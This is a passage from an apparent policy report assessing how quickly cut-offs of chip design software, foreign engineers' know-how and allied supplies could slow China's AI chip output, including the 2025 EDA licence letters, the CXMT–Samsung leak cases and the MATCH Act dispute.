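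The same article puts their combined share of the Chinese market at over 80 percent. A year earlier, the state news agency Xinhua had put it at more than 70 percent, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The three probably didn't gain market share in China during that year, so the difference more likely comes from how the figures were calculated. Siemens is stronger in China than its world share suggests. More than 90 percent of chip designers there use its Calibre software for sign-off, according to a Chinese report relayed by TrendForce.

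The suppliers also have a lot to lose. Synopsys earned nearly $1 billion in China in its 2024 financial year, about 16 percent of its sales, according to Yicai's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. Analysts at a Chinese brokerage expected China to spend 22.2 billion yuan on EDA in 2026, about a sixth of the world total (吴 and 胡, 2025, *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*).

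### Early controls

Huawei lost access to American design software in 2019, when Washington put it on the Entity List. In August 2022, the United States first restricted a type of design software rather than a particular customer, according to *EDA* (李, 2025). The control covers software for designing gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Chipmakers use these transistors in their newest processes, at about 3 nanometres and below. SMIC can't manufacture them in volume, so the control has had little effect on the AI chips China makes now. It would matter if China got EUV machines working and wanted to design chips for the processes they make possible.

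### The cut-off of 2025

On 23 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent letters to Cadence and Siemens requiring a licence for sales of EDA software and technology to anyone in China. Synopsys (2025) announced on 29 May that it had received a letter too, and suspended its financial forecasts. The Bureau had normally used such letters to restrict sales to particular organisations. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) describes this as a new use of the letters, treating all of China as a military risk.

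Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales, deliveries and new orders, and it shut Chinese customers out of its online support portal. The ban also covered employees of foreign companies working at sites in China. It did not affect software that customers had already installed, Kirkland & Ellis note, but those customers could no longer get updates, patches or other services. By mid-June, Synopsys had resumed selling some hardware and IP and partly reopened the portal. It still could not sell its main design programs, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025).

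Most Chinese designers kept using the software they had. Synopsys' head of investor relations, quoted by DIGITIMES, said typical contracts ran for two and a half to three and a half years, so some customers could continue for the time being, but added, "They'll go dark at some point." The restrictions affected new projects sooner. On an earnings call that September, Synopsys (2025) said they had disrupted design starts in China. DIGITIMES reported that its chief executive also said customers had become hesitant about long-term commitments. Meanwhile, investors bought shares in Chinese EDA companies.

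The Bureau withdrew the letters on 2 July as part of a deal over rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware. Ma and Zhong (2025) reported in *US lifts chip design export curbs on China* that Siemens had resumed sales and support by 3 July. Cadence told investors it was restoring access, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

The six-week cut-off is a poor test of how long China could do without the software. If contracts last three years and renewal dates are evenly spread, only about 4 percent came up for renewal in that time. Even if every customer needed a new licence key once a year, only about 12 percent would have needed one. The cut-off also ended long before any chip design started during it could have reached a factory. Its effect on chip output would have been close to zero however much China depended on the software.

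The Synopsys case does show that Washington can cut off software support within days and restore it almost as fast, and that customers start looking for alternatives well before their software stops working. Restoring support was quick because Synopsys only had to reopen its portal and send out keys, whereas a supplier that cuts off scanner parts for six weeks may find the machines stripped when its engineers return.

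### Why denial acts slowly

A factory can keep printing a finished design as long as it has the masks, and the mask maker can replace a worn mask from the stored file. The 950s that Huawei shipped this year were based on design work its engineers had finished well before, so losing the software now would not stop SMIC from making more.

How long installed software keeps running depends on the licence. TrendForce cites a Chinese report that Synopsys issues a new key each year, but that customers could still use the programs after their contracts ended if they did their own maintenance. The claim about continued use is hard to reconcile with the Synopsys official's remark about customers going dark, but it may be true of permanent licences, or of copies whose owners have removed the lock.

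Copying is the weakest point in any software ban. A copied program is easy to move and never wears out, whereas a lithography scanner can weigh 180 tons and photoresist expires. Even a legitimate supplier may not keep its software away from a banned customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) charged Cadence's Chinese subsidiary with 56 violations between 2015 and 2020 for supplying Central South CAD Center, an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. According to BIS, Cadence later agreed to move the contracts, and the software it had already sent, to another company linked to the university. Investigators took years to bring that case, even though it involved an American company with proper sales records. They would have much less evidence if a Chinese designer broke the copy protection on its own copies.

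The main argument on the other side is that chip designers need software updates. A new manufacturing process brings new layout rules and new kinds of transistor, which an old version of the software may be unable to apply or model. Old software also keeps its bugs. A company can manage with it for years if it stays on the same process, but to move to the next process it has to modify its old programs or find new ones.

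SMIC's next process, N+4, is a small step by this measure. Epoch AI expects it to be only about 20 percent denser than N+3, which uses the same general type of transistor as SMIC's 7-nanometre process. SMIC has brought N+3 into production since being placed on the Entity List in December 2020, so it must have workable software for preparing masks, whether foreign, copied or its own.

### Huawei's seven years

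Huawei has gone without normal American support since 2019, so its experience is a far longer test than the six weeks of 2025. The company told reporters in May 2026 that it had mass-produced 381 chip models over the past six years, according to Hindustan Times' *Huawei Says It Has Workaround to Match Leading Chips*. In September it moved up the release of both its 2027 accelerators, the 960DT and the 960PR, according to Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia*.

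The count of 381 is Huawei's own and probably includes many simple chips. There is no public information on which software its engineers used. They may have relied for years on American programs installed before the ban, with Chinese ones filling the gaps. Huawei's record is therefore good evidence that a large company can keep designing accelerators after a cut-off, but weak evidence that Chinese software is good enough by itself.

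### Chinese tools, stage by stage

Empyrean, the best-known Chinese EDA company, started with software for analogue circuits and display panels. It has since moved into digital design, which is most of what an AI chip needs. In June 2026 it introduced Argus, a physical verification program for chips with stacked layers (Cao 2026, *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*). Analysts still expected the Chinese companies to find it hard to catch up with their US rivals.

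Empyrean's results in digital design are modest so far. 聯合新聞網's *讓晶片設計24小時不間斷 陸國產EDA巨頭華大九天殺進Agent賽道* describes a test in which the company's new AI agent generated more than 200 standard cells for an open-source processor. Of these, 118 helped, and the processor's top speed rose from 1.81 to 1.83 gigahertz. The three foreign suppliers have also released agents this year. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) explains that these agents don't replace the older programs, because a proven program still has to check everything they propose. A good agent therefore wouldn't make up for a Chinese company's poor timing program.

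UniVista works mainly on verification. In 2025 it claimed to be the only Chinese company covering the whole verification process for digital chips, according to 环球网's *EDA国产进阶,合见工软以重大技术革新重塑行业格局*. It also sells IP for high-speed connections. The version it launched that year carries 32 gigabits a second on each lane, compared with 200 for the links between Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei designs its own connections, so this gap matters more to smaller companies.

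In late November 2026, Huawei and the Hangzhou company Phlexing announced that they had connected Chinese programs into a single tool chain and tested it on a real chip project. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reported that Phlexing's chairman called this the industry's first successful integration of its kind. Phlexing contributed GloryEX, which extracts the resistance and capacitance of wires, and GloryBolt, which checks the power supply. The two companies have worked on a shared process design kit since 2024 and added 37 features to the products in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026). Xataka's *Huawei acelera su plan para diseñar chips sin depender de Occidente* adds that the chain includes software from Empyrean.

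The table gives a rough judgement of each stage.

| Stage | Chinese suppliers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | UniVista | On sale; claims of full coverage come from the company |
| Logic synthesis, placement and routing | Several small ones | Weakest part of the main design work at advanced processes |
| Wire extraction, power checks | Phlexing | Tested with Huawei on a real project |
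| Physical verification | Empyrean | On sale, but most designers still sign off with Calibre |
| Mask preparation | SEIDA and others | Unproven in public |

According to Xataka, SEIDA, led by a former Siemens EDA employee, promised its mask correction software for early 2024 and has announced nothing since. Qiyunfang, another Huawei-linked company, said in October 2025 that 20,000 engineers were using its programs, but nobody has confirmed that number.

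### Could China design a whole accelerator this way?

Tom's Hardware wrote in May that no Chinese company offered a complete set of digital design software that could compete with American software at advanced processes. The November announcement doesn't contradict this, since Huawei combined several companies' programs and didn't compare them with foreign ones. Reports of the event don't name the chip, the process, or whose software did the synthesis and routing.

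An accelerator is easier to design than one would expect from its transistor count. Much of the die consists of copies of the same arithmetic unit, so engineers can work on one unit by hand for months and then repeat it. A government could also accept a worse chip. If domestic routing software left the wires longer and the chip ran 15 percent slower, the lost computing power would be much less than China already gives up by using older manufacturing processes. The larger danger is that the checks miss a design mistake. The foundry would then have to make new masks and print the chip again, which can take several months.

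On this evidence, Huawei can probably design a usable accelerator for an existing SMIC process with Chinese software alone, though it has not shown a chip designed this way. Other Chinese designers probably can't yet, unless Huawei shares its tool chain with them.

### Buffer, replacement time and window

A new ban on design software would change very little for Huawei, because the earlier ban is still in force. The same is true of Cambricon, which has been on the Entity List since December 2022. The threat of a new ban applies mainly to designers that can still buy the software legally.

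If Washington cut off sales of chip design software, the rival's chip designers would have a buffer of about two and a quarter to three and a quarter years, ignoring illegal copies. The average customer could use its programs for another year and a half if they worked until its three-year contract ran out, or for six months if Washington also stopped suppliers from issuing yearly license keys. A layout finished on the last day might take another nine months to reach volume production, and the chip would then sell for at least a year before buyers expected a better one.

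Replacing the software might take two to four years. Huawei and Phlexing needed about two years to get from their first shared design kit to a connected tool chain. Smaller companies would start with better Chinese programs but have fewer engineers to fix them.

| Designer | Buffer | Replacement time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and others already cut off | Already used | Largely complete | None |
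| Designers that still buy foreign software | 2.25–3.25 years | 2–4 years | 0–1.75 years |

The affected companies would keep making chips with older designs during any window. If they were stuck on N+3 when they could have moved to N+4, they would get about 17 percent less computing power from the same area of silicon, going by Epoch AI's density estimates. That is roughly 170,000 H100e less for every million they would have made. The loss could be larger when memory limits production. If a new design doubled the computing power per gigabyte of HBM, a year's delay would halve the computing power produced that year.

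Beijing could avoid most of this by giving the affected companies' wafers and memory to Huawei. The cut-off would then hurt those companies badly but have little effect on the number of H100e China adds in a year.

Suppliers could make a cutoff take effect sooner by issuing license keys that last three months, or by running the programs on their own servers abroad so customers could not copy them. Chinese companies would be reluctant to put their designs on American servers, and those with copied software would not need to. Cutting off the foundries' mask software as well would affect Huawei's future chips, unlike a ban that covered only designers. But SMIC could still make every chip for which it already had masks, so even this would be too slow to punish a breach of a compute limit within the first year or two.

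## Engineers and know-how

Chinese companies can copy foreign software and, with more difficulty, foreign machines, but using either well requires experience that manuals only partly record. Engineers take that experience with them when they change jobs, and several governments have tried to keep it from reaching China.

### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for things people know but can't fully put into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

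A chip factory's main written instructions are its process recipe, which lists every step with its machine and settings. CXMT's recipe for one generation of DRAM has 615 steps. If each step left 99.9 percent of the dies undamaged, 54 percent would survive the whole process, but at 99.5 percent per step, fewer than 5 percent would. A recipe may not include which settings can safely drift, or what to change when a new machine behaves differently from the old one. Because nobody can be sure which details matter, Intel adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new factory reproduces even minor details of an existing one.

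Aligning the machines also depends on experience. Two scanners of the same model distort a pattern in slightly different ways, and engineers have to match them before one can print on top of a layer made by the other. An experienced engineer may recognise from the errors on a wafer whether the lens has warmed up or the wafer has warped, while a newcomer has to test each possible cause.

These skills matter most in yield learning, the work of finding and removing the causes of defects. Suppose a new process starts with 0.6 defects per square centimetre. In the simple yield model used earlier, 9 percent of dies the size of the Ascend 950's would work. Reducing the defect density to 0.2 would raise the yield to 45 percent. A wafer might take two and a half months to go through the factory, so engineers wait that long for the full result of each change. If they remove 20 percent of the remaining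 defects in each round, reaching 0.2 takes about a year. It takes five and a half months if experienced recruits help them remove 40 percent.

Replacing foreign memory, lithography machines or photoresist also requires yield learning, so the same seven months could come off the time needed to replace any of them. The enforcement window would shrink by the same amount. For HBM, that would cut a window of one to two years by 30 to 60 percent.

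SMIC's best-known recruit is Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who later worked for Samsung and became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. In a resignation letter in December 2020, though he ultimately stayed, he wrote that his team had advanced from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, and that this normally took ten or more. He had reason to stress his own role, and he also had some 2,000 engineers and many foreign machines. But even if he saved SMIC only two or three years, that is longer than most of the windows estimated so far.

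### The American rule on persons

Since 12 October 2022, "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, have needed a licence for certain work that supports advanced chip production in China. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains that the rule applies to goods that American export controls would not otherwise cover. Without a licence, a US person may not ship such goods to an advanced Chinese factory, help someone else ship them, or service them there.

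The thresholds are logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. An analysis published by WITA, an American trade association, links these thresholds to SMIC, YMTC and CXMT respectively. It also disputes the common claim that the rule forced every American in China's chip industry to resign.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security defines "facilitating" a shipment as to "make easier by helping to bring about", and excludes clerical work and legal advice. A manager who decides on restricted shipments needs a licence. The requirement applies only to people who know what the goods are for, but executives may not avoid it by arranging to be kept uninformed. The 2023 revision exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, and excluded sites that develop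 chips but do not produce them.

The Bureau normally refuses these licences unless China can buy an equivalent foreign product that is outside American control. It also warned that anyone who acquired controlled technology in the United States may need a licence to pass it on to Chinese nationals. American law therefore covers some of engineers' knowledge as well as the goods they ship, though it is much harder to detect when someone shares knowledge in conversation.

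### What happened to individual Americans

The week after the rule's release, Gordon (2022) reported in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans...* that it could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives. Jeong, in *What about US export controls...*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* count of 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies. Neither figure covers all ordinary engineers.

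Within days, Naura told its American engineers to stop research and development, according to Tom's Hardware. According to Fudzilla, YMTC also asked its American staff to leave; its chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a US passport, had stepped down shortly before the rule came out. Later, TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working for Chinese semiconductor companies* reported that the restrictions would probably affect fewer people than first feared.

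AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching tools, had the most to lose, because its founder Gerald Yin and several colleagues were American citizens. The company said its business was "operating as normal", according to the South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’*. Two of its American executives, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, gave up their status as "core technical personnel" but stayed with the company, Shen reported in the same newspaper.

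Yin, who had worked for the American toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials, gave up U.S. citizenship and took Chinese nationality. *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington* (Zhang, 2025) reports that AMEC disclosed the change in its annual report in April 2025. By January 2026, Yin, then 82, was planning to sell 0.046 percent of AMEC's shares to pay the resulting tax, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026).

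AMEC's revenue roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, from about 4.7 billion to 9.1 billion yuan. Yin and the two executives never left, so this growth doesn't cleanly show how losing American staff affects a company. The case does show that the rule can fail with the people who matter most, because a founder with decades of experience can change citizenship, which leaves the US government with less power over him.

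### Laws in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Allied governments rely mainly on laws against stealing secrets. A company commenting on the American rule told the Bureau that no ally had similarly restricted its own citizens.

Taiwan comes closest to restricting recruitment itself. Chinese companies need permission to operate there, and in 2022 legislators raised the penalties for those that hire through local fronts. They also amended the National Security Act, which now carries a sentence of five to twelve years in prison for taking secrets about designated core technologies on behalf of China or another foreign power. In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of using a Samoan company as cover to recruit engineers in Taiwan.

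South Korean prosecutors use two laws against technology leaks, one on trade secrets and one on industrial technology, according to *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025). Taking a "national core technology" abroad carries at least three years in prison, with lighter sentences for lesser secrets. In August 2026, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked image-sensor technology while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

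Courts can also enforce a promise not to join a competitor, but slowly. In early 2024, a Seoul court barred a former SK Hynix HBM researcher from working for Micron. He had left SK Hynix in July 2022 with a two-year restriction, so only about five months of it remained when the court ruled.

Companies enforce the Netherlands' 2018 trade-secrets law mostly through civil suits. Since May 2025, Dutch criminal law has also covered more kinds of espionage for foreign governments. The Dutch Ministry of Defence said in December 2025 that it was developing rules for "knowledge institutions" to screen staff who would have access to sensitive technology. That phrase usually means universities and research institutes, so the rules may do little about someone who has just retired from ASML.

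### Samsung's memory process at CXMT

The South Korean cases over CXMT began with an 18-nanometre DRAM process that Samsung had spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won developing, according to TechSpot. Investigators say a Samsung process engineer named Park copied its recipe by hand onto 12 pages in September 2016 and took it to CXMT.

Jeon, a former Samsung manager who planned equipment purchases at CXMT, testified that CXMT's own first recipe was far from complete. After Park arrived, it came together quickly, and the order of its steps hardly changed afterwards, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT highlights tragedy*. In 2018 CXMT committed 1.5 trillion won to buying all the machines for its planned capacity at once, which Jeon said no company would do without being sure that the recipe worked.

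If he is right, CXMT went from the copied notes to a full factory order in about two years. He admitted the charges only on appeal, when he was hoping for a shorter sentence, so there is reason for some caution about his testimony. Most of the other defendants say that they didn't know of any theft and that former Samsung engineers rebuilt the process from experience and memory.

The table gives each person's latest reported status. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* reports the outcome of Jeon's appeal, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports Kim's fine.

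| Person | Role at CXMT | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | Led first-phase development | Convicted; six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won at a retrial in April 2026 |
| Jeon | Managed equipment investment | Convicted; seven years in April 2026, cut to five in October |
| Yang | Led second-phase development | On trial |
| Several team leaders | Ran eight key processes | On trial |
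| Park | Process engineer | Not tried; subject of an Interpol notice, presumably in China |

South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Kim's retrial because lower courts had treated several disclosures as one offence, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. When prosecutors announced charges against ten people in December 2025, they also claimed that the leak had helped China develop HBM, according to Reuters. A company needs a DRAM process to make HBM, but it must also learn to stack dies, and most of CXMT's HBM3E stacks are still defective.

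The defendants' version may worry supplier governments more. Better security at Samsung might have stopped Park if he stole the recipe, but it would have made no difference if a group of former employees could rebuild 615 steps from memory.

### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

The evidence on China's EUV project comes from anonymous sources, and no court has tested it. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) identified the builders of the project's prototype as former ASML engineers. People familiar with the project said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

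China began a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, offering signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. One ASML veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, then recognised former colleagues at his new workplace who were also using aliases. The recruits include recently retired engineers born in China and, according to Reuters, Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. His team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

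The project is also trying to spread what the veterans know. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera over each desk records them, and those who succeed get a bonus. The recordings could preserve some of the know-how that manuals leave out.

ASML has few ways to respond. European privacy law limits how far it can track former staff, and it has found confidentiality agreements hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer, who declared bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether ASML had taken legal action against anyone in the EUV project. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes an observer who blamed a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. But an engineer who retires and takes a job in China doesn't necessarily break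 Dutch law.

Recruiting from ASML has limits. Sources say the prototype trails ASML's machines largely because of its optics. ASML gets its optics from Zeiss, in Germany, so people who spent their careers at ASML know how to fit mirrors into a machine but probably not how to polish them.

### Whether recalling engineers can enforce a limit

Know-how that foreign engineers have already taught can't be cut off the way photoresist shipments can. Industry officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that many South Koreans who joined Chinese chipmakers lost their jobs within three to four years, once they had passed on the core technology and the factories were running. Recalling the engineers after that would have done the chipmakers little harm.

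A government would also have to know where its experts are. CXMT hired some South Koreans through a fertiliser company, and some travelled to its home city of Hefei by indirect routes. Even one departure can be enough to leak the know-how. Suppose 200 people know a process well and each has a 1 percent chance of leaving for a rival in any year. The chance that at least one leaves in a given year is 87 percent. Harsher laws that made each person ten times less likely to leave would reduce that to 18 percent, but the chance over five years would still be 63 percent.

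Employers could pay engineers to stay, but this would be expensive because they can't know whom a rival will approach. CXMT paid Jeon about 2.9 billion won over six years, less than 0.2 percent of what Samsung had spent developing the process. Matching that sum for 200 engineers would have cost Samsung 580 billion won, over a third of the development budget.

Recall also works only once. Washington used most of its power over American staff in October 2022, without asking for a compute limit in return. It could let Americans go back as a reward, but companies that have since trained replacements would need them less. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China locally, so the Dutch and Japanese governments have few citizens there to recall.

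Restrictions on people are more useful when China has not yet mastered the technology. A recruit's knowledge starts to go out of date the day he leaves his old employer, and CXMT can't learn how to bond whole wafers from a 2016 recipe. If Zeiss's mirror makers and SK Hynix's stacking engineers stay where they are, Chinese companies will have to learn those skills by trial and error.

### Buffer, replacement time and window

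For processes already in production, the window is probably close to zero. YMTC, for example, kept producing after its American staff and suppliers left.

Development of a new technology slows as soon as the specialists leave, so there is hardly any buffer. The South Korean engineers' three to four years are a rough upper limit on the time needed to replace specialists, since their employers could evidently manage without them by then. The delay should be much shorter, because work would continue in the meantime. It was seven months in the yield example, and one to two years is conceivable for something as difficult as EUV optics.

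A six-month delay in Chinese HBM would reduce Huawei's 2028 output by about 250,000 H100e, if output would otherwise have grown by 80 percent a year to 1 million. A delay in EUV would not reduce output until the mid-2030s. Neither delay would serve as a prompt penalty for breaching a compute limit.

These figures are weaker than those for memory or photoresist. Nobody has published how many foreign specialists work in China's chip industry or which projects depend on them, and nobody knows how fast CXMT would have progressed without Samsung's recipe. Analysts have no way to measure how much output depends on an engineer's experience, although they can estimate this for a shipment of HBM.

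## Allied consent, retaliation and faster substitution

The windows estimated so far assume that every important supplier of an input stops selling it to China at the same time. Those suppliers answer to at least five governments, and any government that joined a cut-off would cost its own companies sales. China can also retaliate, and losing foreign inputs may push it to replace them sooner.

### Which government controls which input

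| Government | Main inputs | What China still gets | If only this government kept supplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's scanners, parts and servicing | Older scanners, servicing | SMIC could maintain its scanners and add more |
| Japan | Photoresist, mask blanks, Gigaphoton's lasers, Tokyo Electron's machines | Most of these | SMIC would have resist, and some of its scanners would have lasers |
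| South Korea | Most of the world's HBM | Smuggled HBM | The memory shortage would end |
| Taiwan | TSMC's dies and packaging | Nothing advanced, officially | Huawei could bypass SMIC, as it did through Sophgo |
| United States | Design software, Cymer's lasers, machines for etching, deposition and inspection | Software for unlisted companies, some machines for older factories | Some scanners would have lasers, but SMIC would still lack resist |

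AI chips use only a small part of what China's chip industry buys, so a cut-off may fail if even one supplier country keeps selling. Suppose the United States blocks Cymer's laser chambers but Japan lets Gigaphoton keep shipping, and that SMIC has 50 suitable scanners, a third of which use Gigaphoton lasers. About 17 scanners would keep running. With the poor manufacturing process described earlier, they could make roughly 680,000 H100e a year, more than three quarters of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. With the moderate process, four scanners could match Huawei's full estimated output.

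A government that refuses to match American controls on chipmaking equipment may also win business for its own companies. American toolmakers had to leave China's advanced factories in 2022, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could stay. Zhang reports that one stated aim of the MATCH Act, a bill that would make allies match the American controls, is fair competition among toolmakers.

Washington can use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to stop some allied exports without the ally's consent. ASML could hardly defy such a ban, because it needs American parts for its scanners. The rule is harder to apply to photoresist, because a Japanese company can make it with its own formulas in a Japanese plant. But a photoresist cut-off could stop SMIC's production within a year, much sooner than a ban on new scanners would limit it. Japan's consent therefore probably matters more than the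 Netherlands' for a quick penalty, although the Dutch have attracted most of the attention.

### The dispute over the MATCH Act

If allies missed the 150-day deadline, the Senate's version would require the Commerce Department to use the FDPR only once diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm American security, according to Zhang. The administration would presumably judge whether both conditions had been met, so it could probably hold off for some time if it wanted to.

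The Dutch government has formally rejected the US MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and the risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). During a visit to Beijing on 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said his government was focused on preventing the Act from passing. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they are meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).

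Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing POLITICO. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that France's trade minister promised a response if the Act hurt European companies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the administration could choose not to implement the Act.

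Šefčovič also offered to coordinate more closely with Washington on an equal footing. European governments might therefore join a cut-off under an agreement they helped write, even though they object to an American order.

Japan's position on the Act is less clear. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times, so Japan has a commercial reason to resist. But its relations with China have been poor since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China has since restricted exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to Japan. In June 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has urged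 China to withdraw the controls (Jiji Press, *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*).

These measures could make Japan more or less willing to join a cut-off. Beijing has already carried out some of its threats against Japan, so Japan may have less to lose by joining. But Beijing could offer to lift the measures if Japan kept supplying resist.

South Korean and Taiwanese companies seem more willing to follow American rules. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that chipmakers in both places suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after Washington tightened its AI chip controls in November 2026. This evidence comes from a single report, which doesn't name the companies or products.

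If President Trump signs a defence bill containing the Act in late December, the first deadline for allies would fall in late May 2027 under the Senate's version and in late August under the House's. The longest extensions would move these deadlines to late August and late October, respectively. In early December, the head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing as high as 65 percent (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

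Trump and Xi Jinping expect to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. After their meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). If the guardrails came to include a compute limit, Trump could offer to ease controls in return. He would need allies' help to offer resist or servicing. Japan and South Korea are G20 members, but the Netherlands and Taiwan are not.

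### China's means of reply

China's main countermeasure is to withhold minerals. In December 2024, after Washington widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025, as the trade war escalated, it put export controls on seven rare earths, and it broadened them that October. Trump and Xi reached a truce later that month, and China then suspended the 2024 ban and the October measures.

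China's pause on its broader rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, the same day as the trade truce, and its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends on 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The US government estimates that China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium and 36 percent of its mined antimony. If damage grows faster than a supplier's share, as an argument from the theory of coercion holds, the gallium ban is the stronger threat.

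China keeps considerable control over minerals during the truce. Exporters still need licences, and China still bans dual-use exports to American military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war.

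After suspending the minerals ban for a year, Beijing extended the suspension by only two months. A supplier of laser chambers could similarly approve deliveries for only a few months at a time. Short terms like these maintain the threat of a cutoff and give the buyer less time to build up stocks.

China can also impose heavy penalties on foreign companies that break contracts to obey another country's sanctions, under decrees it adopted in 2026, according to IO+. If the MATCH Act required ASML to stop servicing a scanner under contract, ASML would have to violate either American or Chinese rules. The penalties would probably matter most to companies with staff, property or unpaid invoices in China.

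The decrees are a bigger obstacle to a sudden cut-off than to a gradual one. A company can decline to renew a service contract without breaking it, but a penalty for exceeding a compute limit would have to take effect much faster. Suppliers could add a clause in advance that lets them suspend deliveries if inspectors report a breach of the limit, but a Chinese government that had just abandoned the agreement might refuse to honour it.

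### Who would be hurt first

Toolmakers would lose money almost immediately. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025, Zhang reports. (The 33 percent given earlier for 2025 counted only machine sales.) IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in revenue is at risk. The more commonly cited $1 billion to $1.5 billion covers only servicing.

Companies that buy Chinese minerals might have weeks or months before running short if China cut off exports, depending on their stocks. China's mineral controls helped press Washington to back down in 2025, according to The Straits Times. From January 2027, American law will bar the Pentagon from buying Chinese rare-earth magnets, but defence trade associations are asking for delays, according to RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026). The article supports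 the ban and accuses the industry of making excuses, but the push for delays suggests that some companies have not yet replaced their Chinese suppliers, since they would otherwise have little reason to ask for more time.

China has also retaliated quickly against the Netherlands. In September 2025, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. In early October, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and by the end of the month Honda was cutting production in North America because it was short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

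Cutting off supplies would take time to reduce Huawei's output of AI chips. If Japan cut off photoresist without warning, SMIC would probably run out in six to twelve months. A cutoff of laser chambers could take between 20 months and several years to reduce AI chip output. Governments enforcing a limit might therefore face angry carmakers and toolmakers for a year before China made fewer AI chips.

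China would also suffer before its AI chip output fell, because it would have to divert supplies from other chips or lose sales of those chips. Its exports of integrated circuits reached $256.75 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than double the year before (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*), but average prices nearly doubled, so export volume rose by only about 4 percent. Some of these exports probably come from foreign-owned factories that a cut-off might spare, but the remaining exports would still be worth protecting.

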